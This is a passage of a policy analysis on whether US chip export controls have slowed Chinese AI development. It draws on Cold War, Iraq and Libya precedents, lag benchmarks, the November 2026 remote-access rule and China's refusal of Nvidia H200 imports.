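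American intelligence agencies explained Gorbachev's initiatives by Soviet economic decline and by a fear that the military balance would soon shift. In a special estimate in 1986, they named the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield, as Gorbachev's main motive for seeking better relations. They thus credited Soviet concessions to an American programme, much as Jervis would have predicted. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs.

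Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether any of these observers were right. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and an explanation that suits the people giving it can still be partly true. If the agencies made a mistake, it was treating economic need as a reason to dismiss the policy. A government may choose to spend less on weapons because it is short of money, and its neighbours are still safer for as long as it does.

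Her study also found circular reasoning in the estimates. Analysts sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projected forces to infer intentions. An analyst of Chinese AI could do the same. An analyst who assumes that China is racing will take any modest model as the best that China can do and conclude that its capacity is low. The low capacity then appears to confirm that China is racing. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate capacity from something other than the models, such as chip deliveries.

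Leaders have a different weakness, a tendency to trust their personal impressions of rivals. Four summit meetings helped persuade Reagan that Gorbachev was sincere. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. A meeting between leaders could help a government recognise restraint in a rival, but it could also help a dishonest rival fake it.

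### What a government that imposes controls should be expected to believe

A government that restricts a rival's chips can be expected to credit the restrictions when the rival's AI development slows. It already knows of one cause that would be enough to explain the slowdown, so it discounts others. It also knows its own policy better than it knows the rival's internal debates, and it would like the policy to have worked. Because the slowdown is welcome and comes from an adversary, the government looks to the adversary's circumstances to explain it. The analysts who advise the government will probably start from the number of chips the rival has, which the government has been trying to reduce.

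These four tendencies overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent findings would be. The first is also partly justified, because when export controls are a binding constraint, slow progress is poor evidence of deliberate restraint. It would be a mistake, though, to keep attributing slow progress to the controls after better evidence had pointed to another explanation.

The prediction also applies only if a government accepts that there has been a slowdown, since otherwise it can't credit its controls with causing one. Both the Soviet and the Iraqi cases involved long disputes over whether there had been a slowdown.

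### Soviet military spending after the mid-1970s

The Soviet Union did not publish a credible military budget, so the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated how many tanks, aircraft, ships and soldiers the country had and worked out what they would cost. For years these estimates showed steady growth. In 1983 the agency told Congress that growth had slowed. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983) reports that the CIA put growth at 2% a year for 1978–81, down from 4 to 5% a year over the previous decade.

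The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's equivalent, said there had been no slowdown and estimated that spending had grown by 6 to 7% a year over the last decade. Spending that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while at 2% it takes 35. The two agencies reached these different estimates with access to much the same intelligence.

The disagreement mattered politically because Weinberger had cited Soviet growth when asking Congress for larger budgets. That June the Heritage Foundation (1983), a conservative think tank, had argued that Soviet defence spending was still rising at its historical rate of 4% a year. It conceded that weapons purchases might have slowed in nominal terms but saw no weakening of Moscow's commitment.

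Even within the CIA, officials worried about how readers would interpret the new figures. In an internal note from October 1983, filed under the title *Sanitized Version of Paper Given to Joint Economic Committee*, the office of Robert Gates, then deputy director for intelligence, asked for a paragraph or two on Soviet capabilities in the public version of his testimony. The addition would let readers see the spending trend in the context of actual expenditure and forces, especially compared with America's. The request was reasonable because the Soviet arsenal was huge and still growing despite the slowdown in spending growth, just as a country that slows the growth of its training compute may still be adding a great deal of it.

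The two agencies had largely agreed on the facts by March 1986. Their joint report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, put growth at 2% a year for 1974–85, half the rate of the preceding decade. Weapons purchases had risen by only 1% a year for most of that time. The matter was settled mostly because purchases had stayed low for ten years, too long to be a gap between one generation of weapons and the next, which could have explained two or three years. The American government took about a decade from the start of the slowdown to agree that it had happened.

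The agencies found the cause harder to establish. The CIA suggested a mix of technical problems, industrial bottlenecks and policy decisions. Bottlenecks were a natural explanation because Soviet factories were short of energy, metals and rail transport in those years. Richard Kaufman, who worked for the congressional committee that received the estimates, reviewed the possible causes in a 1985 article, *Causes of the Slowdown in Soviet Defense*. The economist Franklyn Holzman returned to the question in *Politics and Guesswork* (1989), a critique of both agencies' methods. Both men took seriously the possibility that Soviet leaders had decided to slow down.

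The main argument that the slowdown was deliberate policy is that the Soviet armed forces had first claim on scarce materials. If the leadership had been determined to keep military purchases growing at the old rate, it could have taken more from civilian industry, as it had done before. A shortage might explain a bad year or two, but a shortage that lasted a decade without the leadership moving resources to relieve it begins to look like a decision. The argument for bottlenecks is that resources can't easily be redirected, since extra steel, for example, does not help a factory that cannot make a new radar work.

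No single piece of evidence was enough to decide between these explanations while the Soviet Union existed, and both could be true. The shortages may have made growth harder and so persuaded the leadership to accept less of it. Some observers attributed the slower growth to bottlenecks alone, as discounting would predict, but at first the main error in Washington was to deny that anything had changed.

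The case is a poor test of whether governments overestimate their own influence. The United States and its allies did restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc, but Moscow mostly caused its own shortages of energy, metals and transport, and American officials had little reason to claim credit for them. They have much more reason to do so with Chinese AI. The two cases also differ in what can be observed, because satellites could photograph tanks and shipyards, whereas a training run inside a data centre looks much like any other work from above. By 1989 Gorbachev had promised cuts in military research, but the two agencies reported that the West had no real way to monitor them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. Most frontier AI development is research that is similarly hard to monitor. But AI companies publish many of their models,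 and outsiders can test them, which they could not do with a new Soviet missile.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under supervision. Economic sanctions were to stay until it complied. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present and without keeping full records, which left it with little evidence that the weapons were gone.

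For the next twelve years, inspectors tried to account for what was missing. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. His defection also led Iraq to admit that it had concealed much of its biological programme. Because this admission proved that Iraq had lied, it carried more weight than his statement that the weapons were gone. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

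The question was settled only after the invasion of Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched suspected sites, read captured files and questioned scientists and former leaders, including Saddam. Its head, Charles Duelfer, published a report in the autumn of 2004, which concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had ended its biological programme a few years later. The absence of chemical weapons and a nuclear programme had therefore gone unrecognised for more than a decade.

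Duelfer also concluded that Saddam's first aim was to have the sanctions lifted, and that he wanted to keep the ability to resume weapons work afterwards. On this account, Iraq held back because of pressure and might not have continued to do so once the pressure ended. In 2002 the US government concluded that its sanctions had failed, though crediting them would have been close to the truth. Defenders of sanctions cited the absence of weapons as proof that the policy had worked, but only after the war.

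The prediction that governments will credit their own controls fails in this case because officials in Washington never saw the welcome behaviour they could have claimed credit for. They expected Iraq to cheat. When inspectors found no weapons, they concluded that Iraq had hidden them well, so an empty site could not count against their belief. Some suspicion was justified, since Iraq had hidden weapons before. But by 2002 hardly any finding short of complete records would have persuaded them that Iraq had disarmed, and Iraq had not kept complete records.

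Duelfer thought that Iraq behaved like a guilty party because Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a 2020 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer based on captured Iraqi records and interviews, puts more emphasis on the risks of disclosure. Each disclosure that might have helped to prove Iraq's compliance also exposed an earlier lie, and Iraqi leaders feared punishment for the lie more than they hoped for a reward. The leaders also disagreed about how much to reveal, and their subordinates did not always carry out orders to cooperate. Foreign observers saw the obstruction and assumed that it came from the top, as Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation would predict.

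China is under no obligation to prove that it lacks an advanced AI model, and no foreign team will search its data centres and interrogate its engineers afterwards, so the kind of evidence that settled the Iraqi question isn't available. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publicise their best work, so it would be more unusual for them to stay silent about a strong model than for a state to stay silent about a nerve agent. But Iraq shows that if Washington came to suspect Chinese companies of keeping their best models secret, it could see each modest public release as a cover for something better.

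### Libya in 2003

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Unlike in Iraq, foreign governments had little trouble establishing the main facts. American and British experts had already visited Libyan sites that autumn. Within weeks of the announcement, aircraft were carrying nuclear equipment and documents to the United States, and international inspectors checked what remained. Their check was good but missed chemical weapons that Muammar Qaddafi had kept back, which the new government declared after he fell in 2011.

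People disagreed about why Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programs for weapons of mass destruction, and there were several possible reasons. The United States imposed sanctions in 1986, and the United Nations followed in the 1990s over the bombing of a Pan Am airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and captured Saddam Hussein six days before the Libyan announcement. Libyan officials had also been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States.

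People tended to credit the policy they favoured. Members of the Bush administration credited the Iraq war, suggesting that Qaddafi feared being next. Former officials who had taken part in earlier talks credited diplomacy. Martin Indyk, who had worked on the Middle East under President Clinton, said that Libya had already offered to give up its weapons programmes in 1999. Others thought sanctions had worn down the Libyan economy. This is the pattern Jervis described, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the president was defending a war and running for re-election in 2004, and politicians' statements in such a year may not reflect their beliefs. The same caution applies to officials who tell Congress that chip controls are working.

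If Indyk was right about 1999, the 2003 invasion of Iraq cannot explain why Libya first became willing to bargain, although it may have hurried the final decision. The United Nations suspended its sanctions in 1999 and lifted them in September 2003, before Qaddafi's announcement. American sanctions were still in force then, and Libya wanted them lifted.

Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock made a fuller comparison in *Who "Won" Libya?* (winter 2005–06), dividing American policy towards Libya into three phases. In the 1980s the Reagan administration relied on unilateral sanctions and force, including air strikes in 1986, and Libya continued to sponsor terrorism. In the 1990s multilateral sanctions had more success and led Libya to hand over the two Lockerbie suspects. The breakthrough on weapons came only in the last phase, when negotiators combined pressure with credible assurances that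 Libya would gain from complying and that the aim was to change its policy, not its government. Jentleson and Whytock also gave weight to Libya's economic problems and to the Libyan officials who wanted to open up the country.

This comparison is informative because some causes stayed roughly the same while the outcome changed. Libya faced American force in both 1986 and 2003, so force alone does not explain the difference. But three phases of one country's history are not enough to separate all the possible causes, and scholars were still arguing about them two years after the announcement.

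Another explanation is that Libya's nuclear programme had mostly failed. After decades of trying, Libya was still far from having a nuclear weapon. It had bought centrifuge parts, machines for enriching uranium and a weapon design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it lacked the engineers and industry to make good use of them. Qaddafi therefore sacrificed less than the word "disarmament" suggests. Rivals would suspect the same of a country that abandoned a large AI project if they thought the project was going badly.

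The parallel is weakest in how Libya made its restraint known. Libya reached a stated agreement with the United States and Britain, announced its decision publicly and let foreigners remove the equipment, so its partners never had to infer restraint from a slow pace. Tacit restraint involves no such agreement, and an AI developer has less to hand over. Libya no longer had the centrifuges once they were shipped to Tennessee, but a company that surrenders a copy of its model may have kept another.

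## How much of China's lag comes from chip controls?

American officials may be right that chip controls have slowed Chinese AI progress, but they have reasons to say so whether or not it is true. To check, an observer needs to know how far Chinese developers trail American ones, and how far they would trail if they could buy any chip they wanted. Researchers' measurements of the first gap range from about two months to about eight. Nobody can measure the second directly, because the controls are in place.

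### How far behind are Chinese models?

China's leading models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed. Many researchers therefore measure how far open models trail closed ones, which roughly compares China with the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the current best open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and a model from the American company Anthropic had reached its score 93 days earlier. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so it was only 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

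The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test than on the choice of day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the Chinese model was about eight months behind by this method. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind.

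The two figures differ because DeepSeek's model did much better on some tests than on others. It scored 96 or 97% on three mathematics contests, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% on a software test that CAISI had kept private, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% on hacking challenges, against 71%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on. CAISI may have had an interest in the result, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but DeepSeek had at least as much reason to choose tests that flattered its model.

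Chinese models seem particularly weak at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure. But in a joint British and American study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

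| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 2 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Barry | Best open-weight model at hacking, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| NIST, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 expressed the gap in scores instead of time and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. This lead is not necessarily shorter than eight months, because a few points can take a long time to gain when models are already near the top of a test. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projected that the latest American measures might widen the gap to as much as nine months. That projection is not evidence that the gap had already widened.

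Trends in the gap are also hard to interpret. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and forecast that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a related index. *Prediction* had also given a reason to doubt the forecast, since the gap averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. When both sides score close to 100% on an old test, the gap seems to close even if the leader has moved on to harder tasks.

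All of these figures compare released models, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the public one.

### Why a lag is not proof of a shortage

Amazon can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's lag must have other causes, such as a late start, different priorities or less successful research. Any of these might also slow a Chinese company with unlimited chips, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of China's lag of three or eight months to export controls.

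The gap between Chinese and American AI narrowed while the United States was tightening the controls. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind. The controls may still have slowed China, which might otherwise have caught up sooner or taken the lead. Chinese companies also had chips bought earlier, overseas rentals, smuggled hardware and distillation to soften the effect. The trend shows China's actual pace, but measuring the effect of the controls also requires an estimate of its pace without them.

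The amount of computing power each country has is a better guide. EconoTimes reports an estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. Of the chips inside China, roughly a third are Chinese-made, another third came in under licence or before the controls, and the rest came in by evading them. The researcher who gave the estimate stressed that it was uncertain, especially for smuggling. If it is roughly right, smugglers supplied about as many chips as China's own factories did, and strict enforcement would have left China with about a third less computing power at home.

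Prices suggest that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. EconoTimes reports that controlled chips have become more expensive inside China. Abroad, the hourly cost of renting an Nvidia B300, a more advanced chip, fell 7% from its level at the end of October, to $7.19, while Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. Many things affect rental prices, and a few weeks is a short time, but an effective control should produce a shortage inside China and spare capacity abroad.

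### What the November 2026 rule restricts

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 comes close to what economists call a natural experiment, because it restricts overseas computing access, which some Chinese developers depend on heavily and others do not. If the heavily dependent developers then slow down more than the others, the rule is a likely reason.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units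 of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed.

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest service without triggering the rule, but a large training run would need far more. Splitting the work between linked data centres does not avoid the rule, which counts them together.

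The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Washington worried that companies there would pass the chips on. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Under this grace period, operators could still serve their existing Chinese customers in late November 2026. Unless operators withdrew early to be safe, the rule had probably not yet reduced anyone's computing power much.

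The rule was also expected. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on it before it was final, so Chinese companies could have looked for alternatives, and data centres could have avoided new Chinese contracts. The bureau had also tightened controls earlier, confirming on 31 May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this settled a doubt left by the withdrawal of the Biden-era rule. A comparison of Chinese progress just before and just after 19 November would miss any effects these events had already had.

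### Three delays and their dates

Z.AI's GLM-5.5, the flagship model that missed its November date, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Z.AI was still training it in late November. The Business Times reports that the company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Z.AI's first delay, past November, would have happened even without the rule, since an unfinished model of that size could not have been made ready in the few days left after the 19th. One of Reuters' sources blamed this delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Only the second delay, from the end of the year into 2027, could come from the rule, and it had not happened yet. EconoTimes relays a simpler version from a television programme, which attributes Z.AI's delay to the latest restrictions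 even though the first delay began before the rule.

Moonshot is the clearest case of dependence on foreign computing. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company rents computing power abroad to train its models, and Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips overseas were crucial to Kimi K3. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the usual six months between its major models could grow to twelve or more if it lost this access entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

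If build time varied inversely with computing power, a doubling of build time would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad. This is only a rough estimate, because K4 will probably need more computation than K3 and the company could put other work aside. Still, the forecast implies that Moonshot doesn't have plenty of idle chips in China. If it did, losing the foreign ones would hardly matter. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro would be about ten months behind by the end of June 2027 if no other open-weight developer released anything better before then. Another developer probably will, and the size of the national gap depends heavily on whether Moonshot's rivals can fill in for it.

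Tencent said in November that its next-generation model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and recover in 2028, and said it would train its next model on Chinese-made chips. It was Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who linked these announcements to American policy. The link is plausible, but Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, so it might have let its model run late for reasons unrelated to that policy.

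Comparing the companies will become more useful during 2027. Sun expects specialist developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot to suffer most, and thinks DeepSeek is better placed because it has worked on efficient designs and has used Huawei chips for some of its training. If Moonshot slows sharply while DeepSeek does not, that will support the view that access to overseas chips was the deciding factor. But safeguards against distillation have probably also hit Moonshot harder, so they could explain the difference too.

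### A tighter limit and a looser one reveal different things

Even if every Chinese company slowed down after the rule, that would show only that the new limit constrains them now. A country that had been deliberately holding back would also slow down if the new limit were below the pace it had chosen. American officials would see that the control worked, and some would wrongly conclude that chips had been holding China back all along.

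Loosening the controls reveals more about how much they had limited Chinese progress. If chip sales resumed and progress soon sped up, a lack of chips must have been one of the obstacles. The US decision in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could have been such a test, but Beijing discouraged some purchases, and other limits may have stopped companies from using the chips they got.

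Chinese companies' behaviour before the rule is better evidence that the old ceiling was already too low for them. They rented chips abroad, paid high prices for restricted hardware, and in some cases bought from smugglers. Companies content with their pace would have had no reason to go to this much trouble. EconoTimes reports that smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

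### Other things that slow Chinese developers

Safeguards against distillation are the strongest rival explanation for the delays of autumn 2026. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Both companies then made their models harder to copy, and these safeguards would remain in place if Washington lifted all export controls. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work, and the company turned to models from Google and Meta instead.

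Chips and distillation are also partial substitutes, so a delay can't be divided neatly between them. A hypothetical developer might take six months to build a model with both foreign chips and distillation, eight with only the chips, nine with only distillation, and fourteen with neither. Losing the chips adds three months if distillation still works and six if it doesn't, so chip controls would cause twice the delay if American companies' safeguards blocked distillation. Anyone estimating how much of the lag comes from chip controls therefore has to specify what else the developer can use.

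Money is another possible limit. DW notes that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing frontier AI. No Chinese developer has spent on that scale, and some data-centre projects in Southeast Asia that might have served Chinese customers have uncertain funding. But a shortage of money is hard to separate from a shortage of chips. Investors are less willing to pay for a data centre that may not get chips, and a company without enough chips to serve more customers has less revenue to invest. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek grew out of a profitable hedge fund, so his remark may not apply to companies that depend on outside investors.

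Demand from users also competes with research for chips. American companies face the same trade-off, but with a much larger stock to divide.

The last rival explanation is that many Chinese companies and officials do not see building the most powerful model as the main goal. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, has emphasised a strategy centred on efficiency and on widespread use of AI in factories, services and government. On this view, part of the lag comes from putting effort elsewhere. Under the definition used here, that counts as restraint if the effort could have gone into stronger models, even though nobody intended to reassure Washington.

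But chip scarcity could have produced this strategy. DW links China's preference for open models and "good enough" technology to the American chip curbs. A country with few advanced chips would be wise to favour cheap models and wide use, whatever it would have preferred otherwise. A 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's search for foreign chips are also hard to reconcile with indifference to the frontier. Chan's account probably fits Beijing's industrial policy and companies that sell AI tools to factories better than it fits the few developers that determine China's place in the rankings.

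### Did the controls make China more efficient?

Some critics of the controls argue that Chinese engineers learned to use computing power more efficiently because chips were scarce. DeepSeek's work is good evidence that this happened. According to its V3 technical report, the company coped with the H800's slower links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

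Efficiency reduces the effect of a chip shortage but does not eliminate it, because a company that trains a good model with 2,000 chips would usually train a better one with 20,000. American developers can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on much larger clusters. Efficiency gains would show that the controls had no net effect only if Chinese engineers would not have made them otherwise, American engineers could not copy them, and they were large enough to make up for the missing chips. The evidence for the first condition is suggestive, and the evidence for the other two is thin.

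China has never received the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, argues that with those machines and steady supplies of other equipment, Chinese factories would by now be making better chips in much larger numbers. If so, the most important effect of the controls is the loss of those chips, which a list of delayed models does not show.

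One objection is that without controls, Chinese AI companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei and other domestic designers would have had fewer customers and less government support. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports experts' view that tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip industry. But more demand doesn't give Chinese factories the foreign tools they lack, and in late 2026 Chinese developers were still trying hard to rent Nvidia chips. So far, Miller's counterfactual explains that behaviour better than this objection does, though it may explain less if Chinese factories learn to do without those tools.

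These positions are partly compatible. The controls could have made Chinese developers more efficient and encouraged a domestic chip industry, while still leaving China with weaker models in 2026 than it would otherwise have had.

### Can lab leaders be believed?

At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, several leaders of Chinese AI laboratories spoke about what slows them down. Bloomberg reported that Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet customers' needs. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, said the gap might be widening.

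The timing is a reason for caution, because five days after the conference the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales to China. Beijing still had to decide how many to let in, so an executive who wanted to buy them had an incentive to tell Chinese officials that the country was falling behind for lack of computing power. It is also easier to blame chips than to admit that a rival's researchers had better ideas.

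The speakers also had incentives not to make these remarks. Z.AI had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days before the conference, so investors might have expected its founder to sound confident. American supporters of tighter controls could quote the remarks as proof that the controls worked, which would not help anyone hoping to buy more chips. Kelley's augmentation principle gives some reason to take people seriously when they say something that could hurt them.

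The speakers also differed in their views. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was more optimistic about China's chances. He named three conditions for success: progress in chipmaking, a stronger market for business software, and more researchers willing to take risks on new ideas. If the speakers had agreed on a lobbying plan, they would probably have talked less about the faults of Chinese research and more about Nvidia.

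Liang made his complaint in 2024, long before Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and the scramble for foreign chips in 2026 is consistent with it. The leading laboratories are therefore probably short of computing power. Their statements are much weaker evidence of how much the shortage delays them, since an executive who wants more chips can exaggerate a real problem.

### How much restraint could the shortage hide?

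The case that a shortage of chips constrains China's leading developers is strong, because they say they need more chips and go to great lengths to get them. The size of the effect is much less certain. Moonshot's six extra months is an insider's forecast of what would happen if one company lost all its foreign access, and safeguards against distillation had already slowed its work. There is no available figure for how much of the current three- to eight-month gap would disappear if the controls were lifted.

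The evidence also concerns companies, and a government can be more cautious than its companies. Officials in Beijing might have limited training runs above a certain size, but if no Chinese developer has been able to reach that size, the record of late 2026 would look the same either way.

China's tenth of the world's computing power is spread among Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, state-backed data centres and many smaller owners. If the government cared only about having the most powerful model, it could requisition enough of those chips for one enormous training run. China's national capacity ceiling is therefore higher than Moonshot's or Z.AI's difficulties suggest. Beijing does not appear to have pooled the chips this way. That is a choice, but not necessarily one made out of caution, since pooling would disrupt the companies that use the chips, and the United States has not pooled its own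 either.

Kimi K3's weak hacking results could reflect another kind of restraint, in which Moonshot decided not to train the model to attack computer systems. But the scores would be similar if Moonshot had lacked the computing power for that training, or if the model had learned from American models that refuse to answer questions about hacking. Moonshot also has less commercial reason to publish a model that is good at breaking into software than one that is good at writing it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the Chinese government wanted a hacking capability, it would not necessarily get it from a model that anyone can download.

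## Has China held back by choice?

The Chinese government has slowed its own AI companies in at least one way, by refusing chips that Washington was willing to sell. The government, or people close to the decisions, gave self-reliance and security as the reasons. There is much less evidence that China has deliberately limited how capable its models become.

### The H20 in 2025

Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In a television interview about the decision on 15 July, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Chinese regulators found his remarks insulting, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Notebookcheck reports that within a week the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, used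 "window guidance", an informal instruction, to tell companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to stop ordering H20s. The country's economic planning agency and its industry ministry joined the effort.

The official complaint was about security. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing laws on data security and personal information (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). It feared that someone could track the chips or switch them off from abroad. Nvidia denied that this was possible. But the Chinese worry had some basis, because two members of Congress had introduced a bill in May that would require exported chips to have security mechanisms for detecting smuggling (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025). In August, *China Urges Firms to Shun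 Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

DeepSeek delayed its R2 model after struggling to train it on Huawei's processors, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected*. The US and Chinese governments probably both contributed to the delay, since Washington had restricted the alternatives and Beijing was promoting domestic chips.

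### The H200 in 2026

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the much stronger H200. In early January 2026, Chinese officials asked some companies to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s. The week Washington formally approved the sales, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter China, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary.

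The officials gave no reasons. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* listed three possible explanations: Beijing might want to protect domestic chipmakers, might not have decided yet, or might want leverage in talks with Washington.

Beijing relented a little in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for frontier training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep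 the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Many of those chips got as far as Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November. That is almost 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Mainland companies wanted them. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

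### What the refusals show

The Chinese state could raise the limit on its companies' computing capacity within weeks by letting the chips into the country. China as a country therefore has some slack, and the US government can see this without inspecting any data centres.

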